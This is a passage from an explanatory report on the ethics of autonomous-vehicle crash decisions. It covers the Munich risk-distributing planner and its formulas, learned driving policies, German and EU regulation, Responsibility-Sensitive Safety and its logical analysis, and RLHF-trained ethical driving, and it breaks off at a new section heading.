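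In preliminary tests, Geisslinger found no significant improvement from planning more than two seconds ahead. This result may depend on the scene, since half a second more would have prevented the crash that de Moura and colleagues simulated.

In the second step, the planner sorts the paths into four validity levels. The lowest contains paths that the car could not physically follow, the next contains paths that lead to a collision, the third contains paths that exceed a maximum acceptable risk, and the highest contains all other paths, which are valid. The planner only considers paths from the highest level that contains any. For example, if overtaking a cyclist would exceed the risk limit, the car stays behind the cyclist, however much time it loses.

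The third step scores the remaining paths. A valid path's score is the usual sum of risk, mobility and comfort penalties, but if no path is valid, only risk counts. In the fourth step, the car takes the path with the lowest score.

Geisslinger and colleagues don't give a value for the maximum acceptable risk, but it can't be zero, because a car that accepted no risk could not drive. They suggest the safety of human drivers as a first indication, but expect the public to demand that AVs be much safer. A follow-up, *Maximum Acceptable Risk as Criterion for Decision-Making in Autonomous Vehicle Trajectory Planning* (2023), proposes weighing risks against benefits, as regulators do when they approve medicines.

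### How the planner estimates harm

The harm to a road user depends mainly on how abruptly the crash changes their speed. For a collision between A and B, with masses m and speeds v, the change for A is

Δv of A = m of B ÷ (m of A + m of B) × closing speed

closing speed = √(v of A² + v of B² − 2 × v of A × v of B × cos α)

where α is the angle between their directions of travel. If a 1,500-kilogram car hits a stationary 75-kilogram pedestrian at 10 metres per second, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 9.5 metres per second and the car's by about 0.5. A second formula turns this into the harm score H:

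H = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁ × Δv − c₂))

The team estimated the constants from American crash records, separately for people inside vehicles and people outside them. For people inside vehicles, c₂ depends on which part of the vehicle is hit. H is the probability that the crash causes at least a serious injury, so the model doesn't distinguish between a crash that would almost certainly break someone's leg badly and one that would almost certainly kill them. The team chose this definition because it did not want to decide whether death is always worse than a lifelong disability.

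The team also gave up some accuracy for fairness. In the records, a crash on the driver's side is worse than the same crash on the other side, because the driver's seat is always occupied and the passenger's often isn't. A planner that used this pattern would be biased toward hitting other cars on the passenger side, so the team made the model symmetrical.

### Four principles in one formula

The risk cost combines four terms. For n road users with risks R₁ to Rₙ, they are:

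Bayes = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ) ÷ n

equality = sum of the differences between every pair of risks ÷ number of pairs

maximin = (largest harm to anyone)^γ

responsibility = r₁R₁ + r₂R₂ + … + rₙRₙ

The Bayes term is the utilitarian policy, expressed as an average. The equality term penalises unequal risks. The maximin term comes from Rawls's theory of justice, but it differs from Leben's version because it looks only at the harm a collision would do and ignores its probability. The exponent γ is at least 1, and raising it shrinks the term. In the responsibility term, each r lies between 0 and 1 and says how far a person is responsible for their own danger. With weights b, e and m, the formula is

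risk cost = b × Bayes + e × equality + m × maximin − b × responsibility

Geisslinger gives three invented choices to show why none of the first three principles is enough alone. Each has two people and two options.

| Principle used alone | Option it picks | Option it rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes | one person has a 50% chance of harm 1.0, the other is safe | both have a 50% chance of harm 0.6 |
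| Equality | both certainly suffer harm 1.0 | one has a 10% chance of harm 0.1, the other is safe |
| Maximin | harms of 0.6 and 0.5, both certain | both have a 50% chance of harm 1.0 |

The second row is decisive, since nobody would want both people to suffer the worst possible harm for the sake of equality. The other two rows are less clear. In the third, maximin picks an option with a total risk of 1.1 over one with a total of 1.0, and someone who particularly wanted to avoid the worst injuries might agree.

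### The planner in the worked emergency

Every option in the worked emergency makes a collision more likely than not, so all three probably fall into the same validity level and only risk counts. With equal weights of 1, an exponent of 1 and no responsibility term, the costs are:

| Option | Bayes | Equality | Maximin | Risk cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 0.228 | 0.298 | 0.500 | 1.03 |
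| Swerve onto pavement | 0.155 | 0.303 | 0.800 | 1.26 |
| Swerve into barrier | 0.188 | 0.175 | 0.500 | 0.86 |

The car hits the barrier. Without the responsibility term, no set of weights would make it brake, because braking is worse than hitting the barrier on two terms and equal on the third. It would swerve onto the pavement only if the Bayes term had at least 80 per cent of the total weight.

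A tiny risk can reverse this choice because the maximin term does not account for probability. Suppose the path to the barrier also carried a one-in-a-million chance of hitting C, with a harm of 0.7. The barrier's cost would rise to 1.06, and the car would brake, probably hitting A and B, to avoid that remote risk to C. Setting the exponent γ to 5 would prevent this, so choosing γ is as much a moral decision as choosing the weights.

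The equality term has a different problem. Suppose the car can reach the barrier by two paths that differ only in C's risk, which is 0 on one and 0.1 on the other. The second path raises the Bayes term by 0.025 but lowers the equality term by 0.05, because C's risk is closer to everyone else's. If the possible harm to C is no more than 0.5, the maximin term stays the same. With equal weights, the car would therefore take the path that endangers C, although nobody benefits. This is the levelling down that made de Moura and colleagues' egalitarian car speed up. With these formulas, it can happen whenever the equality weight is more than half the Bayes weight.

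### Discounting people who break the rules

The responsibility term gives less weight to a person's risk if they helped cause it. Geisslinger and colleagues distinguish three grounds for responsibility. The first is breaking traffic rules. The planner calculates the area that each road user could physically and legally reach, and if a possible collision lies outside it, that road user is responsible. The second is mass. Cars and trucks always carry a small share of responsibility because they create more danger than cyclists or pedestrians do. The third is room to act, which makes the vehicle behind responsible in a rear-end collision.

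In the worked emergency, A and B are crossing against the signal. If the car used only the total-harm rule and discounted their risks by half, the totals would be:

brake in lane: 0.01 + 0.225 + 0.225 = 0.46

swerve onto pavement: 0.02 + 0.60 = 0.62

swerve into barrier: 0.35 + 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.55

With any discount above about 32 per cent, the car brakes instead of steering onto the pavement, which moves the danger from C to A and B. Many people would welcome the change, since C did nothing wrong. But the car now makes the same choice as the selfish car and is likely to hit two people instead of one.

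The full formula in the 2022 preprint divides the Bayes term by the number of road users but does not divide the responsibility term. With four people, A's risk adds a quarter of its value to the cost through the Bayes term, and a responsibility discount of one half subtracts half of its value. Together, these two terms reward the planner for putting A in more danger. Geisslinger and colleagues intended the opposite, since they say the planner never tries to increase a responsible person's risk without any benefit.

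The thesis discusses this danger and divides the responsibility term, too, by the number of road users. With this division and equal weights, the cost is 0.91 for braking and 0.81 for the barrier, so the car still hits the barrier. No permitted discount would change that. Without the division, the cost is 0.58 for braking and 0.66 for the barrier, so the car brakes and probably hits A and B.

The planner also can't distinguish between reasons for breaking a rule. Geisslinger and colleagues concede that a careless pedestrian and one running for their life would look the same. So might a child too young to know the rules. Geisslinger acknowledges that people may see the discount as punishment, and suggests thinking of it as a duty to avoid collisions, like the duty to give way. That is a reasonable description of traffic law, but a driver who fails to give way normally risks a fine, whereas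 the discount exposes the rule-breaker to a greater chance of injury.

The team also hopes the term will discourage people from exploiting cars that give way. The effect would probably be small, because a car with enough room would normally still brake, and pedestrians would have to know about the discount to be deterred by it.

### Two thousand simulated scenarios

Geisslinger and colleagues tested three versions of the planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded on real roads and others designed to be dangerous. The ethical version weighted the Bayes, equality and maximin terms equally. The selfish version minimised only the AV's own risk, and the standard version ignored risk.

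Most risks were close to zero under all three versions, so the team compared the 100 highest values for each group of road users. The standard planner produced the highest risks for every group. Vulnerable road users faced clearly lower risks with the ethical planner than with the selfish one. The AV's own risk was slightly higher, but it rose by less than theirs fell. Vulnerable road users still faced more risk than people in vehicles, because a crash hurts them more.

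The evidence from simulated collisions is weaker. The total harm to other road users was about the same with the ethical and selfish planners. The team attributes the difference from the risk results partly to errors in the risk model and partly to the small number of crashes. Both explanations are plausible, but the crashes are a more independent test, because the risk results come from the same model that the ethical planner is designed to satisfy.

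The other vehicles and pedestrians in the simulation followed fixed paths and did not react to the AV. The team therefore left out the responsibility term, so the experiment did not test the most controversial part of the formula. The equal weights were only an example. The planner's estimates of collision probability covered only uncertainty about where others would go, not errors in the AV's sensors or steering. TUM (2023) announced plans to test the software on the road with its research vehicle, EDGAR.

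Tolksdorf and colleagues count the Munich planner among those that estimate risk only from the AV's perspective. This is only partly fair, because its harm model gives a pedestrian and a driver different harms in the same collision. But the planner uses the same collision probability for both, so it misses the blind-spot case that Tolksdorf and colleagues raise.

### Asking the public for the weights

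Geisslinger designed an online survey, the Ethical Vehicle Experiment, to get the formula's weights from the public. In each of nine questions, participants choose between two ways of distributing risk between two anonymous people, with no mention of passengers or pedestrians. Participants judge as outsiders, which is meant to imitate Rawls's veil of ignorance.

In one question, option A gives the first person an 80 per cent chance of harm 0.6 and leaves the second unharmed. Option B gives the first a 70 per cent chance of harm 0.4 and the second a 20 per cent chance of harm 1.0. The total risk is 0.48 either way, so the Bayes term favours neither option. Option B is more equal, with risks of 0.28 and 0.20 instead of 0.48 and 0, but its worst harm is 1.0 instead of 0.6. Someone who picks A therefore gives maximin more weight than equality, and someone who picks B does the reverse.

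Each answer rules out some combinations of weights, and nine answers leave a small range. If a participant's answers contradict one another or don't fit the formula, the method picks the weights that conflict with them least. The size of that conflict shows how well the three principles describe the person's views, so the survey can also provide evidence against the formula.

The method improves on the Moral Machine by asking about probabilities and not requiring anyone to rank people by age or status. But Geisslinger aimed for only about 200 unpaid participants, and small samples of volunteers rarely represent the public. The survey also does not determine the responsibility discounts, the maximum acceptable risk or γ. Its calculations use an exponent of 1, so if the planner used a larger one, the same maximin weight would protect the worst-off person less than participants intended.

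Geisslinger and colleagues cite a virtual-reality study by Faulhaber and colleagues as evidence that most road users favour minimising total risk. Tolksdorf and colleagues cite experiments by Krügel and Uhl in which human drivers accepted some risk to benefit others. Both findings count against a purely selfish car, but neither shows how much weight equality should have.

### Training a car on the same formula

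Li and Okhrin's *Learning to Drive Ethically* (2025) uses the Bayes, equality and maximin terms to train a neural network instead of scoring paths directly. It uses safe reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to maximize reward while keeping a separate cost below a limit. The reward covers ordinary driving goals such as speed and progress, and the cost is the ethical formula without its responsibility term. A selfish version counts only the AV's own risk.

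Dangerous moments are rare in recorded traffic, so the cost is nearly always close to zero and the network has little to learn from. Li and Okhrin therefore replayed informative moments more often during training. They trained the network on 1,300 scenarios recorded by Waymo and tested it on 75 others. The table shows the average risks for three cost limits, where a lower limit is stricter.

| Cost limit | Others, ethical | Others, selfish | AV, ethical | AV, selfish |
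|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.071 | 0.099 | 0.029 | 0.041 |
| 0.75 | 0.088 | 0.157 | 0.031 | 0.044 |
| 1.0 | 0.099 | 0.119 | 0.031 | 0.025 |

A standard network trained without the cost produced a risk of 0.398 for others and 0.082 for the AV. In one scene, the ethical car stayed behind a cyclist on a two-way road with heavy oncoming traffic, while the standard car tried to overtake.

At the two stricter limits, the ethical car was safer for its own passengers than the selfish car. Li and Okhrin conclude that protecting others also protects the AV. That may be true, since a car that keeps its distance avoids crashes for everyone, but the way the limit works could also explain the result. The selfish car only had to keep its cost below the limit, not minimize it. The ethical cost adds two further terms, so the same limit may have forced the ethical car to drive more carefully. The results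 also varied a lot between scenarios. At the strictest limit, the ethical car's risk to others was 0.071 ± 0.074.

The training method mattered as much as the moral formula. Li and Okhrin also tested a simpler network with no memory of earlier moments. At the strictest limit, its ethical version exposed others to a risk of 0.213, compared with 0.158 for the selfish version, which suggests that a car could fail to follow the moral formula even if engineers wrote it correctly.

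### Whether the weights hide the moral choice

A critic can say that the Munich planner only moves the conflict between moral theories into the weights instead of resolving it. Kirchmair and Paulo made a related objection in 2023. Tolksdorf and colleagues summarise it as saying that the planner takes some principles out of context, and that these directly conflict in certain situations. The weights then determine which principle the planner favours, and it is hard to recognise a moral position in a number like 0.4.

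Even with equal weights, the worst possible harm has about four times as much influence as total risk in the worked emergency, because the three options differ by up to 0.30 on the maximin term but by at most 0.07 on the Bayes term.

Some of the planner's moral choices come from how it calculates costs, so they can't be found by looking at the weights. The team divided the Bayes term by the number of road users and the equality term by the number of pairs, to make costs comparable between scenes. If a pedestrian has a risk of 0.01 and the AV has none, these two terms add 0.015 to the cost when nobody else is around, but only 0.0015 when 18 other people are standing safely nearby. The cost of a delay doesn't shrink in the same way, so on a busy street, saving time could outweigh more danger to the same pedestrian. The maximin term and the risk limit would offset some of this.

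In the planner's defence, its formula makes the choice open to inspection. Other planners distribute risk only implicitly, but anyone can read this one's terms, change a weight and see what happens. The published code, TUMFTM's *EthicalTrajectoryPlanning*, includes settings for the ethical, selfish and standard planners, and a computer with a suitable graphics processor can rerun all 2,000 scenarios in about 48 hours. The problems with improbable collisions, levelling down and crowded streets all follow from the published formulas, so a regulator could find them before the car was on the road. People might notice a selfish rule in a company's private software only after enough crashes.

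This reply is weaker for the trained version. Li and Okhrin also publish their reward function, which gives the same penalty of 15 for driving off the road as for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. The car doesn't necessarily treat the two as equally bad, because a separate ethical cost also discourages hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. The formula alone doesn't show how the car will behave, so someone would have to test the trained network to find out.

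Being able to inspect the weights also leaves open who should choose them. Geisslinger and colleagues want a consensus among all road users, but leave room for different countries, cultures and even individuals to set their own weights. If individuals could choose, the formula would become a more complicated ethical knob, and owners would have the same reason as before to set it in their own favour.

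## The German ethics code and rule-based driving

Germany tried to settle some of these choices in advance by having a public body write rules for every manufacturer. In 2016, the transport minister appointed a commission of 14 people, including lawyers, philosophers, engineers, a Catholic bishop and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, chaired it. The Ethics Commission's *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017) contains 20 rules. Most concern licensing, liability, data and the handover of control between car and driver, but Rules 7 to 9 cover crashes a car can no longer avoid.

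### Rules 7, 8 and 9

Rule 7 puts human life first, so a car must accept damage to property or harm to animals if this prevents an injury to a person. The Commission knew that property damage could lead to greater harm, such as an oil spill from a road tanker or injuries to many people after a crash cuts a city's power. It kept the rule because engineers could implement it and it offered the greatest potential for reducing accidents in most cases.

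Rule 8 concerns choices between one life and another, which the Commission thought nobody could program in a way that was ethically beyond question. Under German law, a driver who kills one person to save others acts unlawfully, but a court may find afterwards that the driver was not culpable. The Commission doubted that anyone could turn such verdicts into general instructions written in advance. Its example is a car on a hillside road that comes upon several children playing. A human driver can choose to go over the cliff, but if a programmer makes that choice, even correctly, the decision that the driver should die is no longer the driver's own.

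Rule 9 strictly prohibits distinctions based on age, gender, or physical or mental condition. It also prohibits offsetting victims against one another, though it adds that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". Under the same rule, people involved in creating traffic risks must not sacrifice people who are not involved.

The ban on offsetting is hard to reconcile with the permission to reduce injuries. The ban follows a 2006 Constitutional Court judgment on the Aviation Security Act and hijacked aircraft. The court rejected sacrificing innocent people to save others because it would treat them as mere instruments. The permission rests on a comparison with compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand but lowers everyone's risk. Programming that minimises victims could be justified in the same way if it reduces every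 road user's risk equally.

That condition is hard to meet, because a car that swerves towards the smaller group might raise the risk to someone who walks everywhere and stays on the pavement. The Commission also refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. It allowed that the answer might be different if several people were already in imminent danger and the only question was how many to save. Its members reached no consensus on this and recommended further study.

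For a programmer, general programming and offsetting differ little. All crash software is general because it is written before anyone knows who the victims will be, but it always runs in a particular emergency and compares the particular people involved.

### What became law

The German Act on Autonomous Driving took effect in July 2021. *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (Kirchmair, 2023) traces which of the Commission's rules the Act includes. The Act requires every AV to have an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If the system must choose between harming different legal interests, such as life and property, it must give human life the highest priority. If it can't avoid endangering one life or another, it must not weigh the lives by personal characteristics.

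The act has no general ban on offsetting victims and no duty to save the larger group. The government gives its reasons in the explanatory notes to its bill, the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021). It preferred an abstract rule that sets limits for programmers because any list of verdicts on individual dilemmas would have gaps. Kirchmair objects that this leaves manufacturers a lot of freedom over life-and-death decisions that companies have no right to make. He thinks a law meant for software has to contain numbers.

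A Mercedes representative had said that the company's self-driving cars would put their occupants first. A 2022 decree added what Kirchmair calls the "Mercedes rule", which prohibits this and so makes purely selfish cars illegal in Germany. Under the rule, if a car can avoid endangering its occupants' lives only by endangering other people's, it must not put protecting its occupants above protecting the others.

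The decree, formally the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), was last amended in May 2026. It also requires the car, before a collision, to detect road users, uninvolved people, animals and objects, predict how they will move, weigh the risks to everything the law protects, and brake or swerve accordingly. The decree doesn't fix how much each risk should count, but it does contain one number of the kind Kirchmair wants. The car must assume that other moving vehicles can decelerate at no more than 10 metres per second squared.

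### The worked emergency in Germany

The code counts against swerving onto the pavement, because the car would be sacrificing C, an uninvolved bystander, to save A and B. The decree's ban on favouring occupants doesn't protect C, because the swerve would save the pedestrians rather than the passenger. C's legal protection therefore comes mainly from ordinary traffic law, which the act requires AVs to obey and which keeps cars off the pavement.

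The choice between braking and the barrier is less clear. The barrier has the lower total risk (0.75 against 0.91), which fits the permission to reduce injuries. The decree also bars the car from braking merely because braking is safer for P. But the Ethics Commission holds that nobody has a duty to sacrifice themselves for others, even if this is the only way to save them. P is in almost no danger until the car turns towards the barrier, so the possible exception for people already under threat covers A and B but not P.

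Much depends on whether A and B count as "non-involved". Pedestrians create little danger for anyone else, which suggests that A and B are non-involved. If so, the car must not protect P at their expense. But they are crossing against the signal, which suggests that they helped create the risk. A manufacturer could defend either choice.

Kriebitz, Max and Lütge (2022), in *The German Act on Autonomous Driving*, note that the act doesn't define personal characteristics, so it is unclear whether a car may treat a jaywalker differently from someone who is obeying the law. If jaywalking counts as a personal characteristic, the responsibility discount in the Munich planner would be illegal in Germany. Kriebitz and colleagues think it plausible that the act follows the Commission on offsetting lives, but they want lawmakers to state this clearly instead of leaving it to companies. Lütge was a member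 of the Commission.

### The EU report and binding rules elsewhere

In September 2020, an expert group appointed by the European Commission published 20 recommendations, which the Munich team drew on for its planner. According to Kirchmair, the group declined to offer a concrete solution to every dilemma, partly because it might be hard for a car to switch from ordinary risk management to a special procedure for dilemmas. The group recommended handling dilemmas through principles for distributing risk, and involving the public in choosing those principles. It also wanted AVs to reduce the extra danger that vulnerable road users face, and asked governments to investigate when an AV may break a traffic rule.

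Those recommendations are not binding, but EU law now contains rules much like Germany's. Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, which sets the requirements for approving fully automated vehicles, prohibits weighting lives by personal characteristics and prioritising people inside the vehicle over people outside it. Under the regulation, the car's strategy for avoiding or softening a collision should also take account of how vulnerable the people involved are. In the worked emergency, considering vulnerability favours the barrier, because a car body protects P but not A or B.

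UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, sets rules for preventing crashes rather than for choosing between victims. The system must not cause collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable, and it must avoid a collision when it can do so safely without causing another. This duty to avoid collisions does not specify what the system should do when every option leads to one.

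Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a standard for overall safety instead. The government must write safety principles designed to make AVs at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and the roads safer than they would be without AVs. A utilitarian car and one that always brakes in its lane could both meet this standard, because it doesn't specify how a car should distribute harm in a single crash.

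Federal safety standards in the United States mostly regulate equipment such as brakes and airbags, while individual states decide whether and how driverless cars may operate. In China, Shenzhen's 2022 regulations on intelligent connected vehicles determine who pays after a crash. If the car is at fault, the driver is liable, or the owner or manager if there was no driver. The liable party can seek compensation from a manufacturer whose product was defective. Liability rules give companies a financial reason to avoid harm, but they don't specify whether engineers should program a car to brake or hit a barrier.

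### Rules as constraints, costs and priorities

A trajectory planner can't apply a phrase like "highest priority" until an engineer turns it into mathematics. *Incorporating Ethical Considerations Into Automated Vehicle Control* (Thornton, Pan and colleagues, 2017) matches constraints to deontology and costs to consequentialism. A constraint excludes every path that breaks a rule, while a cost only makes such paths score worse, so a large enough benefit can outweigh the penalty.

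Suppose the car in the worked emergency minimises total risk but also has a rule against driving onto the pavement. If the rule is a constraint, the car cannot choose the pavement and hits the barrier. If the rule is instead a penalty added to the pavement's total of 0.62, the car hits the barrier only if the penalty is above 0.13. A penalty of 0.2 would protect C. But if ten pedestrians were crossing instead of two, each with the same risks as A and B, the barrier's total would be 2.35 and the penalty would have to exceed 1.73 to protect C, so a car with a penalty of 0.2 would swerve towards C.

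Constraints have the opposite weakness. If the rule is "endanger nobody", no path in a dilemma satisfies it, so the planner has no path to choose. Engineers often deal with this by adding a slack variable, which lets the car break the constraint by some amount but adds a heavy penalty. The constraint then works like a cost in dilemmas, where the difference between the two matters most. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021) add in *Algorithmic Ethics* that it is generally impossible to say plainly what a particular choice of costs and constraints implies. An engineer can lower a weight without knowing which obligations the car has gained or lost.

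Another solution is to rank the rules. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020) use this approach, known as lexicographic optimisation, in *Ethical Decision-Making Platform in Autonomous Vehicles*. The controller first does as well as it can on the most important objective. It uses the next objective only to choose among the options that are still equally good, and so on down the list. In the worked emergency, the order decides everything:

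| Whose risk the car minimises, in order | Choice |
|---|---|
| C, then A and B, then P | hits the barrier |
| C, then P, then A and B | brakes in its lane |
| A and B, then C, then P | swerves onto the pavement |

A strict order of objectives needs no weights and always gives the planner an answer. But it lets a trivial gain on one objective override a huge loss on the next. Suppose hitting the barrier were certain to kill P and would lower the combined risk to A and B only from 0.90 to 0.89. Under the order in the table's top row, the car would still hit the barrier.

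The priority of life over property has the same problem if a car applies it to every risk. An empty AV would have to wreck itself to spare someone a one-in-a-million chance of injury. To prevent this, an engineer could have the car ignore differences in risk below some threshold, but setting the threshold would be a moral choice, much like setting a weight.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of driving rules from Mobileye, an Intel-owned company that makes driving systems. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua published it in 2017 in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. The rules are meant to prevent all accidents if every road user follows them, and to make it possible to tell who broke them if an accident does happen.

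The best-known rule defines the safe gap to the vehicle in front. It assumes the worst: the front vehicle brakes as hard as it can, while the car behind keeps accelerating until it responds and then brakes only moderately. The smallest safe gap is

gap = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² ÷ 2b − v₂² ÷ 2B

where v₁ is the speed of the car behind, v₂ the speed of the vehicle in front, ρ the response time, a the highest acceleration during that time, b the least braking that the car behind must then apply, and B the hardest braking of the vehicle in front. If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero.

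Suppose both vehicles are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour), the response time is 0.5 seconds, a is 2, b is 4 and B is 8 metres per second squared. Then

gap = 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 = about 40 metres

or two seconds of travel. Once the gap is smaller than this, the car behind must brake at b or harder after its response time. If it fails to and hits the vehicle in front, it is to blame.

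The safe gap depends heavily on the assumed braking rates. If engineers assume the car behind will brake at 6 instead of 4, the gap falls to 22 metres. If they use the German decree's figure of 10 for the vehicle in front and leave b at 4, it rises to about 45. Shorter gaps let a road carry more traffic but leave less margin if the brakes or the road are worse than expected, so whoever sets these values decides how much danger is acceptable.

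RSS was not designed to choose between victims. One of its rules, which closely resembles the UN regulation, requires a car to avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another. All three options in the worked emergency endanger somebody, so the rule doesn't select one. RSS could, however, help establish whether the AV had been driving too fast for what it could see, and therefore whether it shared the blame with A and B.

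### What follows from the rules

The RSS proposal contains precise equations, but it states broader principles, such as "Right-of-way is given, not taken," in ordinary English. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2020), in *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety*, translated some of these principles into deontic logic, which is designed for reasoning about obligations and permissions. It allows for a car failing to do what it should, whereas in ordinary logic anything necessary is also true. The logic they chose represents possible futures as a branching tree, gives each future a value, and counts something as an obligation if all of the car's best available actions guarantee it.

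Shea-Blymyer and Abbas reworded the right-of-way rule to say that a car without the right of way must not proceed. An obvious translation of the rule, that no car may proceed unless every other car has given way, can oblige a car to do something outside its control. If a car is sliding on a wet road and can't help proceeding, it can comply only by making every other car give way, so it becomes obliged to do so. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also had to add that some car must receive the right of way, since otherwise all the cars at a junction could follow the rule and never move.

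Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also reach a more serious conclusion, that RSS permits an AV to facilitate accidents between other vehicles. Under RSS, an AV is responsible only for avoiding its own collisions. Yet a car that brakes repeatedly can make the driver behind do the same, until a third car hits the second. A sudden move across two lanes can startle another driver into hitting someone else. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas interpret RSS as allowing a car to refrain from refraining from such an accident, which in their logic is equivalent to bringing it about.

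The equivalence is valid, but the translation into logic can be challenged. In the logic, a car brings about an accident only if its action guarantees one that it could have prevented, but erratic braking usually only makes an accident more likely. Having no duty to consider other people's collisions is also weaker than deliberately choosing not to refrain from causing them. Even without the logic, the examples show a gap in the rules. Lin's imagined AV, which turns out of a truck's way at a junction and lets the truck hit children, would satisfy a rule that covers only its own collisions.

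Translation can also change what a rule requires. RSS is meant to let cars change lanes without waiting forever for a perfect gap. In the 2020 paper, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas expressed this as an obligation not to insist on waiting, which would sometimes require a car to force its way in. In the 2021 version, this became a permission, so a car could wait indefinitely. Engineers at two companies could each choose a different translation and both believe they had followed the rule.

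The logic gives little guidance once a crash is certain. In the 2021 version, a duty to prevent a collision with the car ahead disappears when no available action can prevent it. An alternative duty not to cause the collision deliberately remains, but any action the car takes satisfies it. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas left out the two rules that bear most directly on the worked emergency. One covers areas of limited visibility. The other, which they considered too vague to formalise, is about avoiding one accident without causing another.

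### Predictable cars and harmless breaches

The best argument for rules is that other people can rely on them. If AVs never drive onto an occupied pavement, C is safe from them there whatever happens in the road, and doesn't need to know how many people are crossing or how the car estimates injuries. C can't rely on a utilitarian car in this way, because a small change in its estimates can change its choice.

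Rules also make it easier to check a car's behaviour, before and after a crash. A court can compare a recorded gap with the required one more easily than it can decide whether a weight of 0.4 was reasonable. The German bill requires owners to store data on accidents and near-accidents, and the decree allows the licensing authority to demand access to a manufacturer's software and algorithms. But this advantage depends on precise rules. An inspector can test whether a car uses age in its calculations, but can't test whether it "reduces harm" enough unless somebody defines "enough".

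Bracanović's objection to using people merely as a means also supports a rule against trading lives. Kirchmair argues that this objection is weaker on the road than in the hijacking case, because a car usually compares chances of avoiding harm rather than certain deaths. He concludes that the European Convention on Human Rights, unlike German constitutional law as most German scholars read it, doesn't prohibit a car from minimising the number of victims. Since even ordinary driving shifts risk from one person to another, a complete ban on offsetting would forbid driving. The ban can therefore apply only above some level of risk, which neither the code nor the act specifies.

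The objection to rules is clearest if we remove the bystander from the worked emergency. Swerving onto the empty pavement would then endanger only P, with a risk of 0.02. An absolute ban on leaving the road would still limit the car to braking or the barrier, which both carry far more risk, and no one would benefit. A better rule would prohibit endangering people on the pavement rather than driving on it. But the car would then have to confirm that the pavement was empty, so this rule would depend more on sensors and estimates than a simple ban does.

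German law has a procedure for harmless breaches of traffic rules, but it works only when there is plenty of time. Under the bill printed by the Bundestag, an AV that can continue only by breaking a traffic rule must first put itself into a safe state. It then proposes a manoeuvre to a human supervisor, who can approve it remotely. If a truck had stalled beside a no-passing line, for example, the supervisor could let the AV cross the line once the road was clear. If the supervisor ordered a manoeuvre that would endanger someone, the AV would have to reject it. When an AV is about to hit A and B, there is no time to consult a supervisor, so its programmers must decide in advance whether it may cross an empty pavement.

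## Training a car on human moral judgments

Programmers can collect people's judgments about crashes and have software infer a moral rule for the car from them, instead of writing every rule themselves. People's judgments then supply at least part of the ethical formula, whereas Li and Okhrin trained their car on a formula that researchers had written.

### From pairs of choices to a driving policy

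In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice and colleagues at Stony Brook University use reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that AI companies also use to make chatbots behave as people prefer. People compare two possible actions by the car and pick the more ethical one. A neural network called a reward model then learns to give each action a score that fits those picks. It relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns pairwise comparisons into scores:

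probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

If the scores are equal, the probability is 50 per cent. It rises to 73 per cent if A leads by one point and 95 per cent if A leads by three.

A second network, the policy, learns which action to take by trying actions in scenarios. After each try, training makes high-reward actions slightly more likely. The reward model supplies 70 per cent of the reward, and a hand-written safety score supplies the rest. The policy takes over only when ordinary braking can't prevent a collision, and it decides whether the car stays on course, swerves left or swerves right.

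The researchers wrote 200 collision scenarios, 160 for training and 40 for testing. Each was a list of 40 numbers, such as the car's speed and the number of pedestrians in each direction. A codebook listed the utilitarian action for each scenario, meaning the one with the fewest pedestrian casualties. After two million training steps, the policy trained on human preferences matched the utilitarian action in 17 of the 40 test scenarios (42.5 per cent). When the researchers removed the reward model and trained the policy directly on the hand-written reward, its accuracy peaked at 90.3 per cent.

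Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the raters rewarded self-sacrifice and inaction, even when steering towards a smaller group would have reduced casualties, and that the car learned this preference. In their view, the car learns ethics "as humans live it" rather than as philosophers define it.

### Two raters and a car that never turned left

The experiment supports very little of this. Only two people, both from a college population, supplied the preferences, and the researchers acknowledge that the result may not hold for anyone else.

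It may not even describe the pair. The trained policy did not swerve left in any of the 200 scenarios, although left was correct in 100. Raters who disliked redirecting harm might produce a car that rarely swerved, but this car did swerve right. The lack of left swerves could also explain the supposed self-sacrifice that the paper reports in about half of the scenarios. A training fault is at least as likely an explanation as a moral preference. In a graph caption, the paper attributes the behaviour to the reward model overfitting to noise in the ratings, but its discussion section states that the behaviour is not a model failure.

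The two accuracy figures are also hard to compare. No whole number of correct answers out of 40 gives 90.3 per cent, so that figure probably comes from a different set of trials. The 90.3 per cent is the best score during training, while 42.5 per cent is the score at the end.

The label is an odd version of utilitarianism because it counts pedestrians but not passengers. In the worked emergency, the pedestrians' combined risk is 0.90 if the car brakes, 0.60 on the pavement and 0.40 at the barrier. The barrier would therefore be the right choice under the label, whereas the pavement is the right choice under a full utilitarian count. A rater who admired self-sacrifice would also choose the barrier. Under this label, endangering the passenger to spare pedestrians should have raised the car's accuracy, so it is unclear how a preference for self-sacrifice could have lowered it.

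Mbrice and colleagues also trained a "Kantian" car, whose correct answer was to stay on course in all 200 scenarios. A program that always gave that answer would have scored 100 per cent, so the car's score is not evidence that a car can learn Kantian ethics. The researchers present this condition as a control, which showed that their training software worked.

### Theories that vote

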